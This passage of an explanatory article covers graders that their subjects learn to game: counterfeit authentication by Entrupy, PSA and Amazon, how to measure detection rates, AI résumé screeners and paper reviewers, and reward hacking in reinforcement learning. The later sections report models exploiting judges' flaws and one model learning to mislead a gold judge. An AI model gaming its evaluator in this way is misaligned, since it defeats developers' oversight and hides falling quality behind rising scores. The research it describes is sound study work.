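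Braverman and Garg suggest measuring less precisely. In some of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate when applied to noisy measurements than to exact ones, because noise makes adapting less worthwhile. It can also treat groups more equally when they differ in how hard they find it to adapt. A platform can also commit to this approach more easily, since it can't use details it never collected.

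### How large a penalty has to be

So far, a fraudulent seller who fails has mostly lost only the cost of trying. A penalty changes that calculation. If a passed fake earns *G* and the grader catches a share *p* of fakes, fraud loses money on average once being caught costs more than

*G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

For a fake that earns $400, the figures are as follows.

| Share of fakes caught | Smallest penalty that removes the profit |
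|---|---|
| 90% | $44 |
| 70% | $171 |
| 40% | $600 |
| 10% | $3,600 |

If counterfeiters adapt and detection falls from 70% to 40%, a $200 penalty no longer deters them. An operator that sets penalties using the old detection rate will set them too low.

An account ban costs a fraudulent seller only as much as a replacement account. If a broker sells one for $150, a ban alone doesn't deter fraud even when the platform catches 70% of fakes. The same ban could cost an honest seller with years of good reviews thousands of dollars. Identity checks help mainly by making replacement accounts more expensive.

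Confiscating the goods adds to the penalty. If the fake cost $80 to make, losing both it and the account costs the seller $230, which is enough to deter the seller at 70% detection but far too little at 40%. A platform that returns rejected goods gives up this extra penalty and lets the seller try again elsewhere. But a rejected bag may be genuine, and confiscating a real $2,000 bag costs its owner much more than a counterfeiter loses on an $80 fake.

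Lawsuits can impose much larger penalties, but on fewer people. Amazon says it has pursued more than 32,000 "bad actors" in 14 countries since 2020 through lawsuits and criminal referrals. If only one in 100 sellers caught with a fake paid a court award, and there were no other penalty, the award would have to exceed about $17,100 to deter fraud at a 70% detection rate. Sellers would find it harder to treat prison as a business expense, and Amazon says raids on counterfeiters in China led to some prison sentences.

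### Guarantees and the remaining risk

A guarantee can compensate a buyer who has paid for a fake, which punishing the seller doesn't do. It also gives the grader a financial reason to avoid false acceptances. If PSA lowers a trading card's grade on review, it returns the card and refunds the difference in value. But the guarantee has many exclusions, which determine who bears the rest of the risk. *A Warning to the Community*, a post on a collectors' forum, quotes several of them.

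The person who originally submitted the card can't claim compensation. This stops someone from getting an altered card past PSA and then demanding payment for the mistake, but it also excludes an honest owner who didn't know about the alteration. PSA also won't pay if the card has left its case or the case shows signs of tampering, because a fraudster could otherwise swap in a worse card and claim for it.

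Two other exclusions leave more risk with innocent buyers. PSA can deactivate a card's certification number, and anyone who buys the card afterwards isn't covered, so a buyer needs to check the number before paying. PSA also doesn't always print "Altered" on its labels, partly for lack of space, so a buyer must treat a card labelled "Authentic" as possibly altered and can't claim if it is. Cardlines' *Recent Controversy Exposes Problems With PSA Autograph Authentication* criticizes such exclusions and notes that PSA also caps its payments.

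PCGS, which grades coins, also excludes the original submitter from its guarantee. CGC's guarantee for video games covers the submitter, but only up to the value they declared, and pays nothing to an owner who hasn't lost money. CGC's *Services Terms and Conditions* for comics requires customers to state that they have no reason to believe an item is fake or has undisclosed alterations. CGC could therefore have a claim against a dishonest customer, but it would still have to prove what the customer knew.

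### Wrongly rejected sellers and their appeals

Penalties also fall on honest sellers whose goods the grader rejects by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted bags are fake, and the grader catches 40% of the fakes and rejects 2% of genuine bags. The marketplace would then penalize 20 fraudulent sellers and 19 honest ones.

With a penalty of $600, an honest seller expects to lose $12 per bag through such mistakes, compared with about $3.40 when a penalty of $171 was enough. A seller who makes less than $12 per bag would do better to leave the marketplace. The higher penalties needed when detection gets worse can therefore drive out honest sellers, starting with those with the smallest margins.

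A good appeal process reduces this harm and weakens deterrence only slightly. If appeals reverse 80% of the wrongful rejections and 5% of the correct ones, the effective detection rate falls from 40% to 38%. To compensate, the penalty has to rise to about $653, but an honest seller's expected loss still falls from $12 to about $2.60 per bag, plus the trouble of appealing.

For an appeal to work this well, the reviewer needs better evidence than the original grader, such as a purchase receipt or a physical examination. Running the same model on the same photographs would mostly repeat the mistake. The seller also needs to know why the item failed. A fraudulent seller might use that explanation to improve the next fake, so the platform could describe the fault it found without revealing everything it checked. A fee that the platform refunds after a successful appeal would discourage people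 from appealing just to learn about the rule.

Sellers' options vary, and eBay's Australian sellers cannot appeal. Amazon acknowledges that its protections can create "friction" for sellers and offers them an Account Health Dashboard, which tracks their compliance with its policies. In its announcement, Amazon reports how many offenders it has pursued and how many goods it has seized, but not how many sellers it has penalized by mistake or how many appeals sellers have won.

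A platform can hold back the disputed payment until an appeal is decided, instead of closing the seller's account. A wrong verdict then delays the payment but does not put the seller out of business.

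## Measuring a grader whose subjects adapt to it

To set a penalty that deters fraud, an operator needs to know what share of fakes its grader catches. Operators usually measure this by running the grader on a test set, a fixed collection of items already known to be genuine or fake. But the fakes in that collection usually date from before counterfeiters learned how the current grader decides. Counterfeiters may have changed what they submit since then, so the measured share may not hold for current fakes.

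Entrust's *Detecting fraud in the age of AI* (2025) reports that the company's system for verifying identity documents had a false acceptance rate of 0.0% on 835,834 documents from a public dataset. With so many documents, this is unlikely to be luck. But the dataset is fixed, so the test doesn't measure how well the system catches forgers who change a rejected document and try again.

Adding recent submissions to the test set helps, but those submissions show how sellers responded to the previous grader. Góis and colleagues proved that even if the training data include some adaptation, a grader that relies on spurious features can make arbitrarily large errors once subjects adapt to it. A fixed test set is still useful for checking that an update hasn't made the grader worse at catching old fakes.

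### What 99.86% accuracy could mean

Entrupy advertises an accuracy of 99.86% but doesn't explain how it calculates the figure. Its terms of service define "Authentic" and "Unidentified" but not accuracy. Entrupy's *How does footwear authentication work?* gives the percentage without a sample size, a test date or separate error rates for fakes and genuine goods.

The simplest reading is that Entrupy judges 99.86% of all items correctly. Suppose customers submit 10,000 items and, as an illustration, 8.4% of them are fake, which is the share of handbags and sneakers that failed Entrupy's checks in 2024. Entrupy then misjudges 14 items out of 840 fakes and 9,160 genuine items. If all 14 are fakes that passed, 1.7% of the fakes got through. If all 14 are genuine items that failed, Entrupy caught every fake and wrongly rejected 0.15% of the genuine items. Accuracy is 99.86% in both cases. A grader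 that passed everything would be 91.6% accurate on these items and catch no fakes.

An older pair of figures shows how much the definition of a false positive matters. In Eagle News' *Gadget spots fake luxury handbags with a 98.5 percent accuracy rate*, Srinivasan, Entrupy's chief executive, also gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. At 98.5% accuracy, Entrupy would misjudge 150 of the 10,000 items. If a false positive is a fake that passes, about one of those mistakes would be a fake that passed and the other 149 would be genuine items that were rejected. If it is a genuine item flagged as fake, about nine of the mistakes would be false positives and the other 141 would be fakes that passed, or 17% of all the fakes.

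It is also unclear which items and decisions the 99.86% covers. Entrupy has used two further results, "Invalid" for unusable photographs and "Not Supported", which may not count towards accuracy. In its 2025 data on the clothing brand BAPE, 85.19% of items were unidentified and 11.11% authentic, which leaves nearly 4% with neither verdict. For footwear, Entrupy guarantees accuracy only on new shoes. Entrupy also says at least one expert reviews every authentication, so the figure probably reflects the work of both the model and its human reviewers.

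Entrupy's stated accuracy has also changed less than its service. In *5 Qs for Vidyuth Srinivasan, Co-Founder and CEO of Entrupy* (Trate, 2022), Srinivasan said accuracy was 99.1%. By October 2025, when Entrupy announced its clothing service, the figure was 99.86%. After the switch from microscopes to phone cameras in May 2026, Entrupy's App Store listing still gave 99.86% for bags, sneakers and clothing. The error rate is unlikely to be the same to a hundredth of a percentage point across three kinds of goods and two kinds of camera, so Entrupy probably didn't measure each separately. Even a test with 14 mistakes in 10,000 items, which would give 99.86% accuracy, would only show that the true error rate was probably between 0.08% and 0.23%.

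### A new fake that always passes

Suppose all 14 mistakes are fakes that passed, and counterfeiters then develop a fake that always passes. It replaces 100 of the 840 fakes, and the grader does as well as before on the other 740.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes passed | 14 | 112 |
| Share of fakes passed | 1.7% | 13% |
| Items flagged | 826 | 728 |
| True accuracy | 99.86% | 98.88% |
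| Accuracy on the old test set | 99.86% | 99.86% |

The last row doesn't change because the old test set contains none of the new fakes. If the company instead counted mistakes that customers reported and it confirmed, the figure would change only if someone discovered the fakes and reported them.

The rules in Entrupy's *Financial Guarantee* for sneakers could keep many missed fakes from leading to successful claims. Only Entrupy's direct customer, usually a shop, can make a claim. It must do so within a year, and only for shoes it has sold and then taken back from the buyer. Independent experts then examine new photographs. If they confirm that the shoes are genuine, the shop pays a $75 fee.

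When a shop has authenticated shoes as a service for somebody else, it receives only $50 for a successful claim and loses $75 on a failed one. Even ignoring the paperwork, a claim is worth making only if the shop is more than 60% sure the shoes are fake, since at 60% the expected gain and loss are both $30. Entrupy's terms also forbid customers from publishing disparaging remarks about the company, which could discourage them from reporting mistakes publicly.

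Counting confirmed claims can also overstate the grader's mistakes. Entrupy pays when the experts can't reach a conclusion, so some of the shoes it pays for may be genuine.

### Fewer fakes or a worse check

In the table, the grader flags 98 fewer items after the new fake appears. An operator who didn't know about the new fake might conclude that counterfeiting had declined. The number of fakes caught is

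volume × share of fakes × detection rate.

With 10,000 submissions, the fall from 826 to 728 could mean that the share of fakes fell from 8.4% to 7.4%, or that detection fell from 98% to 87%. The count alone can't show which. The yearly totals from StockX and PSA have the same problem.

*Amazon Anti-piracy Seized 15 million Counterfeit Products Globally* (Calviño, 2025) reports that Amazon seized more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2024, eight million more than in 2023. Amazon again reports more than 15 million for 2025. Counterfeiting and detection may still have changed that year, because a 25% rise in counterfeits and a 20% fall in the detection rate would leave the total the same.

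The number of tests can also be misleading, because it would rise if Entrupy signed up more shops, even without more counterfeiting. Fashion Dive reports that Entrupy's tests increased by 40% to 50% in 2024 and that Srinivasan took this as a sign of a growing counterfeit market. But the share of items that failed fell slightly.

An operator that knows its grader's error rates can estimate the true share of fakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *a* is the share of items flagged, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, the estimated share of fakes is

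(*a* − *r*) / (*d* − *r*).

Suppose a grader flags 8.4% of items, including 1% of the genuine ones. The estimated share of fakes is 8.3% if the grader detects 90% of fakes, but 12.5% if it detects only 60%.

To find *d* and *r*, people have to check a sample of the grader's verdicts by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an AI judge passes 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, and about 200 hand-checked answers are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

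The correction works when the share of fakes changes but the two error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied error rates measured on one set of comparisons to another kind of comparison, and called the assumption that the rates would stay the same "plausible but untested". The assumption is less plausible in a marketplace, because counterfeiters are trying to lower the detection rate. An operator that keeps using last year's 90% detection rate after the actual rate has fallen to 60% will underestimate the share of fakes by a third.

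*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. In the example, lowering the detection rate from 90% to 85% raises the estimate from 8.3% to 8.8%, while lowering the rate from 20% to 15% raises the estimate from 39% to 53%.

If a grader flags nothing, the correction can't help. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The AI judge behind the check often described such defects in its notes, but the check flagged a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. An operator therefore has to measure the accuracy of the final verdicts as well as the judge's ability to notice problems.

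### Why submissions aren't a sample of the market

Even a perfect grader would measure only the share of fakes among the goods people submit. Fakes will look rarer than they are in the wider market if people who know a bag is fake avoid platforms that check, and more common if careful shops submit only the bags they doubt.

A few customers can also dominate the figures. In Entrupy's 2025 data, Arizona supplied 21.4% of the clothing that US customers submitted, and 97% of it failed. Since nearly all clothing submissions came from the Americas, Arizona accounts for about 60% of all failed clothing. Without Arizona, the failure rate would have been about 18% instead of 35%. Kansas, with less than 1% of the US population, supplied another 23.1% of US clothing submissions, which suggests that a few large customers account for the state figures.

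A grader's rules can change who submits what. Under its terms, Entrupy treats an unusually high rate of unidentified results as a possible sign of a counterfeiting scheme and can close the account. This helps stop counterfeiters from testing their products, but it also gives honest pawnshops a reason not to submit their most doubtful goods.

Official data have similar gaps. The OECD, which uses customs seizures to study the trade in fakes, notes that authorities often find patent-infringing goods only after they have entered a country. Customs data therefore contain few of them, even if many are on sale.

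### Re-inspecting a random sample

The most direct way to find missed fakes is to re-examine a random sample of passed items. Entrust's *AI Transparency Notice* says the company reviews about 3% of its identity checks at random each month to estimate false acceptances and false rejections. These reviews exclude customers who opt out of having their data used for machine learning, so the estimates miss any fraud concentrated among them.

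A random sample of passed items can contain no bad ones even if the grader has passed some. If 0.3% of passed items were bad, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In general, when no bad items are found, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of items inspected.

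In the Entrupy example, 9,174 items pass before the new fake appears, and 0.3% of those is about 27 fakes. A sample of 1,000 with no fakes therefore couldn't confirm that only 14 had passed. But a sample of that size would probably reveal the new fake, because the average number of fakes in it would rise from 1.5 to 12.

A sample of 1,000 passed items could easily miss a rarer fake. If the fake made up one in 10,000 passed items, the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The operator can inspect a larger share of expensive or newly released goods, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

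As with appeals, the second inspection needs better evidence than the first. StockX has the shoes in its building and could open up a few pairs or send them to the brand. Entrupy would have to ask a shop to send the item in, and by then the shop may have sold it.

Some companies look for their own mistakes in other ways. The authentication company LegitApp has an internal team that double-checks its results and, if it finds an error, starts a guarantee claim without waiting for the customer to notice, according to its *Financial Guarantee Policy* (2026). Amazon has begun using AI agents to search continuously for products that got past its controls. A targeted search like this can find more bad products than random inspection, but it can't show how common they are, because it focuses on places where bad products seem likely.

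### Planting known fakes

An operator can also mix known fakes into ordinary submissions, as PSA does with counterfeit cards. This measures the detection rate directly and doesn't depend on how many fakes sellers send. The estimate is rough when few fakes are planted. If the grader misses two of 100, the true miss rate could be from about 0.5% to 7%.

The main weakness of planting fakes is that an operator can plant only the kinds it has. A fake that always passes won't be among them until somebody discovers it by other means. The planted items, including their accounts and photographs, must also look like normal submissions, or human reviewers may recognize the test.

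Testing a grader on pairs of nearly identical items can show what it responds to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends such tests for AI judges, for example comparing a concise answer with a padded version of it. A phone marketplace could photograph one phone in good and bad light, then scratch it and photograph it again. The grade should change with the scratch and not with the light. The same work recommends reporting error rates separately for good and bad items, at the threshold operators use in practice.

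### Test purchases and returns

Buying goods at random from the marketplace tests the whole process, including whether the seller sends the item in the photographs. But a thousand pairs of sneakers at $150 each would cost $150,000, although the buyer could resell the genuine ones. Fraudulent sellers may also learn to recognize test accounts and send them genuine goods.

Returns and complaints are cheaper because customers supply them anyway, but they miss fakes that buyers never notice, and they arrive late. Suppose buyers report 2% of missed fakes within a month and 10% within a year. A grader passed 50 fakes last January and 100 this January. By the end of February, last year's fakes have led to five reports and this year's to two, so the grader seems to have improved when it is missing twice as many. The operator should compare the two groups at the same age. After one month, last year's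 fakes would have led to one report and this year's to two, which correctly suggests that the grader got worse, but these counts are far too small to be sure. The length of a guarantee also limits how long the data keep coming, and LegitApp's guarantee lasts only 90 days.

### Tracking errors after each update

An operator that regularly re-inspects a random sample can group the errors it finds by how long the current model has been in use. Suppose inspectors find two missed fakes per 1,000 passed items in the first month after an update, four in the second and seven in the third. After the next update, the number falls back to two and then climbs again. That pattern suggests counterfeiters need a month or two to learn each new model.

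New products could cause the same pattern, since a model knows less about goods released after its training. As with the Etsy listings, we can't identify the cause from a change over time alone. Comparing frequent sellers with occasional ones would help, because unfamiliar products should cause errors in both groups, while adaptation should show up first among frequent sellers.

The method needs many inspections. At two missed fakes per 1,000, a weekly sample of 250 would contain an average of one every two weeks, so the operator would have to combine the results from several updates. The method would also miss adaptation that happens within days and any fake that the inspectors can't recognize.

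### Measuring what it costs to pass

All these methods count mistakes that have already happened. An operator can also estimate how vulnerable the grader is by asking testers to get failing items accepted as cheaply as possible. If a "good condition" label is worth $30 and the testers can get a typical bad phone labelled for $12, sellers have good reason to do the same. The cheapest method the testers find matters more than the average one, because sellers can copy it.

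Shoe counterfeiters may be able to learn what to change at low cost. Entrupy sells a letter for $15 that lists the inconsistent regions of an unidentified item. An honest shop can use the letter to support a refund claim, but a counterfeiter could use it as a list of things to fix.

The result depends on how well the testers search for changes that would get a rejected subject accepted. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) compares two automatic search methods. One, based on a constrained optimization technique, consistently got more subjects accepted than gradient descent, a standard method that works in small steps. Both counted only subjects who really could pass at an acceptable cost, so gradient descent made the same models look safer than they were. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* proves that, under minor conditions, the search that gets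 the most subjects accepted is also the one that best matches the true best response. An operator can therefore compare search methods without knowing the best response. Even the best available search gives only an upper limit on the cost of getting accepted, because a counterfeiter may find a cheaper way.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) applies this kind of pressure to rubrics, the lists of criteria that AI judges use to score answers. An AI adversary tried to write answers that broke the real requirements but scored at least as well as an ordinary answer. It succeeded 64% of the time against a deliberately naive rubric, and in none of 45 attempts against one built from the real requirements. That rubric shared its criteria with the final check, which makes the second result less impressive. A milder test picked the highest-scoring of five answers written without an adversary. In the 13 tasks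 suitable for this comparison, it never passed over an honest answer for a dishonest one. A grader can therefore do well on ordinary answers and still be vulnerable to someone trying to fool it.

The operator should run the same test on good items that the grader wrongly rejects, because a grader that is harder to game can also raise costs for honest sellers. Suppose a stricter phone grader raises the cost of getting a bad phone approved from $12 to $40, and the cost of getting a wrongly rejected good phone approved from $5 to $35. If the label is worth $30, the stricter grader would deter both sellers.

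## AI judges outside marketplaces

AI models also screen job applications, help review scientific papers and score other models' answers. The people and systems they judge can adapt, as sellers do, but the costs, feedback and possible penalties differ.

| | Job applications | Scientific papers | Models in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adapts | Applicants | Authors | The model, which the training algorithm changes |
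| Cost of adapting | A few minutes with a chatbot | About $0.25 for an automated rewrite | Computing time, but no charge for any particular change |
| Feedback | Usually one decision per application | A few reviews per submission | A score for every answer |
| Penalties | Rejection or dismissal for false claims | Rejection for breaking a conference's rules | Nothing beyond a lower score |
| Ground truth | The work of the people hired | No agreed measure | Checkable answers in some subjects, human judgement in others |

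Applicants and authors can get more feedback in private by running a similar model on their own drafts, much as card sellers use grading apps.

### Screening job applications

It may matter which chatbot an applicant uses to rewrite a résumé. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the same work history. Each model then compared its summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

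The larger models strongly favoured their own writing. Xu and colleagues measured how much more often a model picked its own version than the other, after allowing for the quality of the writing. For the major models, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 80 points means that the model picks its own version 90% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. If 10 in 100 human-written résumés succeeded, 12 to 16 in 100 of those written with the employer's model would.

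The new summary doesn't make anyone better qualified, so this is gaming by the definition used for sellers, even if the applicant chose the chatbot by chance. Telling the model to ignore where the text came from reduced the bias, as did taking a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognizing their own writing. The reductions ranged from 17% to 63%, but even the largest would leave about 30 points of an 80-point gap. The study used models from 2024 and earlier and showed them only the summaries, without specifying a job, so an employer's system might behave differently.

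Screeners also respond to presentation in ways that applicants can't easily predict. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in up to five ways, such as bullet points, paragraphs or AI-polished prose. The most accurate of the small open models they tested scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs. Yet changing only the presentation altered 29.6% of its comparisons and up to 45.6% of the other models'. These figures include ties that became preferences, so not every change reversed a ranking.

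AI judges make some errors even when no one adapts to them. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that four models comparing two résumés picked the stronger one more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time. Applicants don't control the order, but an employer could run each comparison both ways.

When rewriting takes little effort, employers also lose information they used to get from the effort behind an application. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where human employers choose among written proposals. Before chatbots, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took time, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job. After chatbots spread, employers gave tailoring much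 less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

In the phone example, reaching the threshold was a burden on honest sellers. Here the effort was useful because able workers, Galdin and Silbert estimate, found it easier to write a good proposal. When they simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real loss may be smaller. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that AI drafting makes cover letters less informative, but a given freelancer still had more success when they spent longer editing the draft.

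An employer eventually learns how well its hires can work but learns nothing about the applicants it rejected, just as nobody corrects the record when a genuine bag fails authentication. Penalties for lying about a degree don't apply to an applicant who describes a real one in the style the screener prefers. A supervised work test would give the employer evidence that rewriting an application can't change.

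### Reviewing scientific papers

AI-written reviews are already common at some conferences. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. A commercial detector classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated.

To test whether authors could exploit this, the researchers had a model rewrite 60 of the submitted papers in a single pass, without human checks or new experiments. They tried four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. That gain would raise a paper's overall average by about 0.1 points if AI wrote 21% of its reviews, and by the full 0.45 if AI wrote all of them. A 0.1-point rise matters mainly to papers close to the acceptance threshold.

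*Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial automated edits raised the overall AI score of 36% of papers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 1.21 points out of ten from changes in presentation alone when authors could consult the AI reviewer repeatedly. More feedback probably helps raise scores, although the two studies used different papers and models.

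Clearer writing could make a paper better, so some of the 0.45 points may reflect real improvement. Baumann and colleagues counter that the rewrites mainly added cautious or emphatic words, and that the more substantial additions were mostly interpretations the results didn't support. They based this on examining the edits, and didn't ask experts whether the new versions were easier to follow.

Another objection is that human reviewers are unreliable too. In an experiment at the NeurIPS conference, other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *Review Arcade* found that AI scores agreed with human scores about as well as human scores agreed with one another. Baumann and colleagues, however, found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. They argue that human errors partly cancel out because reviewers differ,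 whereas AI reviewers tend to make the same errors. A rewrite that raises one AI reviewer's score is therefore likely to raise another's, and the single-pass rewrites in their study raised scores from all three reviewing models.

Nobody can settle which reviewers are right, because there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality. Human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than AI scores did, but the people who made those decisions had read the reviews, so this doesn't show that human scores were a better measure of quality.

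Conferences can punish authors, who have careers and reputations to lose. ICML, another machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026 over reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. But conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing, so paying $0.25 for a rewrite doesn't break the rules.

A conference can also reduce the reward for gaming by using AI reviews only as advice. AAAI, a general AI conference, added AI reviews to human ones in its 2026 round. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy, but found that the AI had trouble judging which problems were important.

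### When the score rises and quality falls

Developers use AI judges to train other models through reinforcement learning. The model in training answers many prompts, a judge scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judge is often a reward model, which has learned from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

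score = true quality + bias + noise.

Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by exploiting the judge's biases, such as a bias toward long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when training exploits these biases and true quality stalls or falls. If true quality declines as optimization continues, they call the decline reward-model over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then selected or trained for answers that a small model scored highly, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

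The simplest method they tested, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would normally write. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gain in gold score closely followed

*d*(α − β*d*).

Here α is how quickly quality rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β), which is 2 when α is 1 and β is 0.25.

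| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who saw only that score would keep optimizing. With reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also peaks and then falls.

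Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Simple random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because true quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score.

### What later experiments added

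Gao and colleagues found that more labels improved the result, but they had no clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. The greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, optimizing further risks losing quality without raising the limit on what the data can support. Labels also become much less valuable as they accumulate. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The formula fitted tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

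Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-judge design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to imitate it. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the models trained with them eventually received their maximum score of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

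High agreement on a fixed test set did not reveal that training against these judges would lead to reward hacking. The largest judge's agreement with the gold judge was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Giving it criteria written by the gold judge raised this to 0.90, but training against it still led to reward hacking. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising during training, but the trained model the researchers inspected had learned to mislead the gold judge too. A stronger model is therefore not a safe substitute for ground truth.

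Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a model in training will exploit first. They used mathematics problems, where a simple program could check the answers. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose the model gives 256 answers per training step. A kind that makes up 1% of them, and that the judge accepts 60% of the time, earns about 1.5 rewards per step, while a kind that makes up 4%, and that the judge accepts 30% of the time, earns about 3.1, so the model should exploit the second flaw first.

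Twelve of their 36 main runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, this product correctly identified the flaw that was exploited first, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only six. Exploitation began after the flaw had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. The researchers also compared two related judges on hard problems. The judge with 97.9% accuracy on a fixed test led to exploitation in all three runs, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. To see any exploitation within 300 steps, however, they first had to teach the model to produce worthless answers occasionally. The experiment is therefore a better guide to which flaw will be exploited first than to how often developers will meet the problem.

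### Where the comparison with sellers breaks down

Training reinforces whatever has already earned a reward, whereas a seller in the strategic classification model knows the rule and works out the best response to it. A subject who knew the judge's rule and could change freely would immediately choose the flaw that the judge accepts most often. Models did this in only half of the runs with exploitation, so trial and error better describes their behavior at first. The difference may shrink with longer training, because in six runs another flaw became common later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first.

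The developer also has far more control than a marketplace does. It owns both the judge and the model, can read every answer, and can go back to a version from before the decline, whereas a marketplace can't undo what a counterfeiter has learned. When one company's judge evaluates another company's model, the relationship is closer to the one between a marketplace and its sellers, because the second company may profit from a high score whether or not the model deserves it.

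Training is also meant to change the model being judged. Unlike a fake bag, a model can really improve, so a judge that prevented every change would be useless.

Another difference is that a counterfeiter pays for each refinement, while a model in training faces no inherent penalty for one change rather than another. Its developer can add one by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the score, which gives the result the same form as a seller's reward minus the cost of changing. Unlike a well-chosen authenticity check, this penalty applies to improvement as well as gaming.

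That may be why the evidence on it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, both a KL penalty and a method that favours flatter regions of the reward kept the judge's scores more reasonable and limited hacking. In the best-of-*n* example, a penalty that kept *d* near 2 would prevent the later losses, but the developer would need ground truth to know that the peak was at 2.

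### Which remedies still work in training

A model in training, unlike a seller, has no money, goods or account to lose. A developer can deduct points when it catches a worthless answer, and training will produce fewer of that kind. But the kinds the judge never catches still earn full reward, and training can try a great many. One of Liu and colleagues' longest runs scored at least 1.2 million answers, compared with 200 verdicts a month for the busy counterfeiter. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one flaw in four further runs, the model exploited a different one each time.

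Hidden tests still work if their results don't feed back into training. The developer can keep a set of questions with known answers, compare the model's accuracy on them with the judge's scores, and stop training when the two diverge. The test should rely on a different kind of check, such as a program that verifies the answer or a person with time to investigate, because another AI judge may have the same weaknesses. If the developer repeatedly picks whichever version of the model does best on the hidden test, the test gradually becomes another target.

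New human labels help a reward model for the same reason that new fakes help an authenticity grader. As the language model changes, people can label its latest answers and the developer can retrain the reward model on them. If the developer does this *k* times at equal distances, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. They assumed that α and β stay the same each time, and they didn't test the prediction. The labels also have to reflect what people would conclude after checking an answer carefully, or the reward model will learn to give high scores to answers that only look right.

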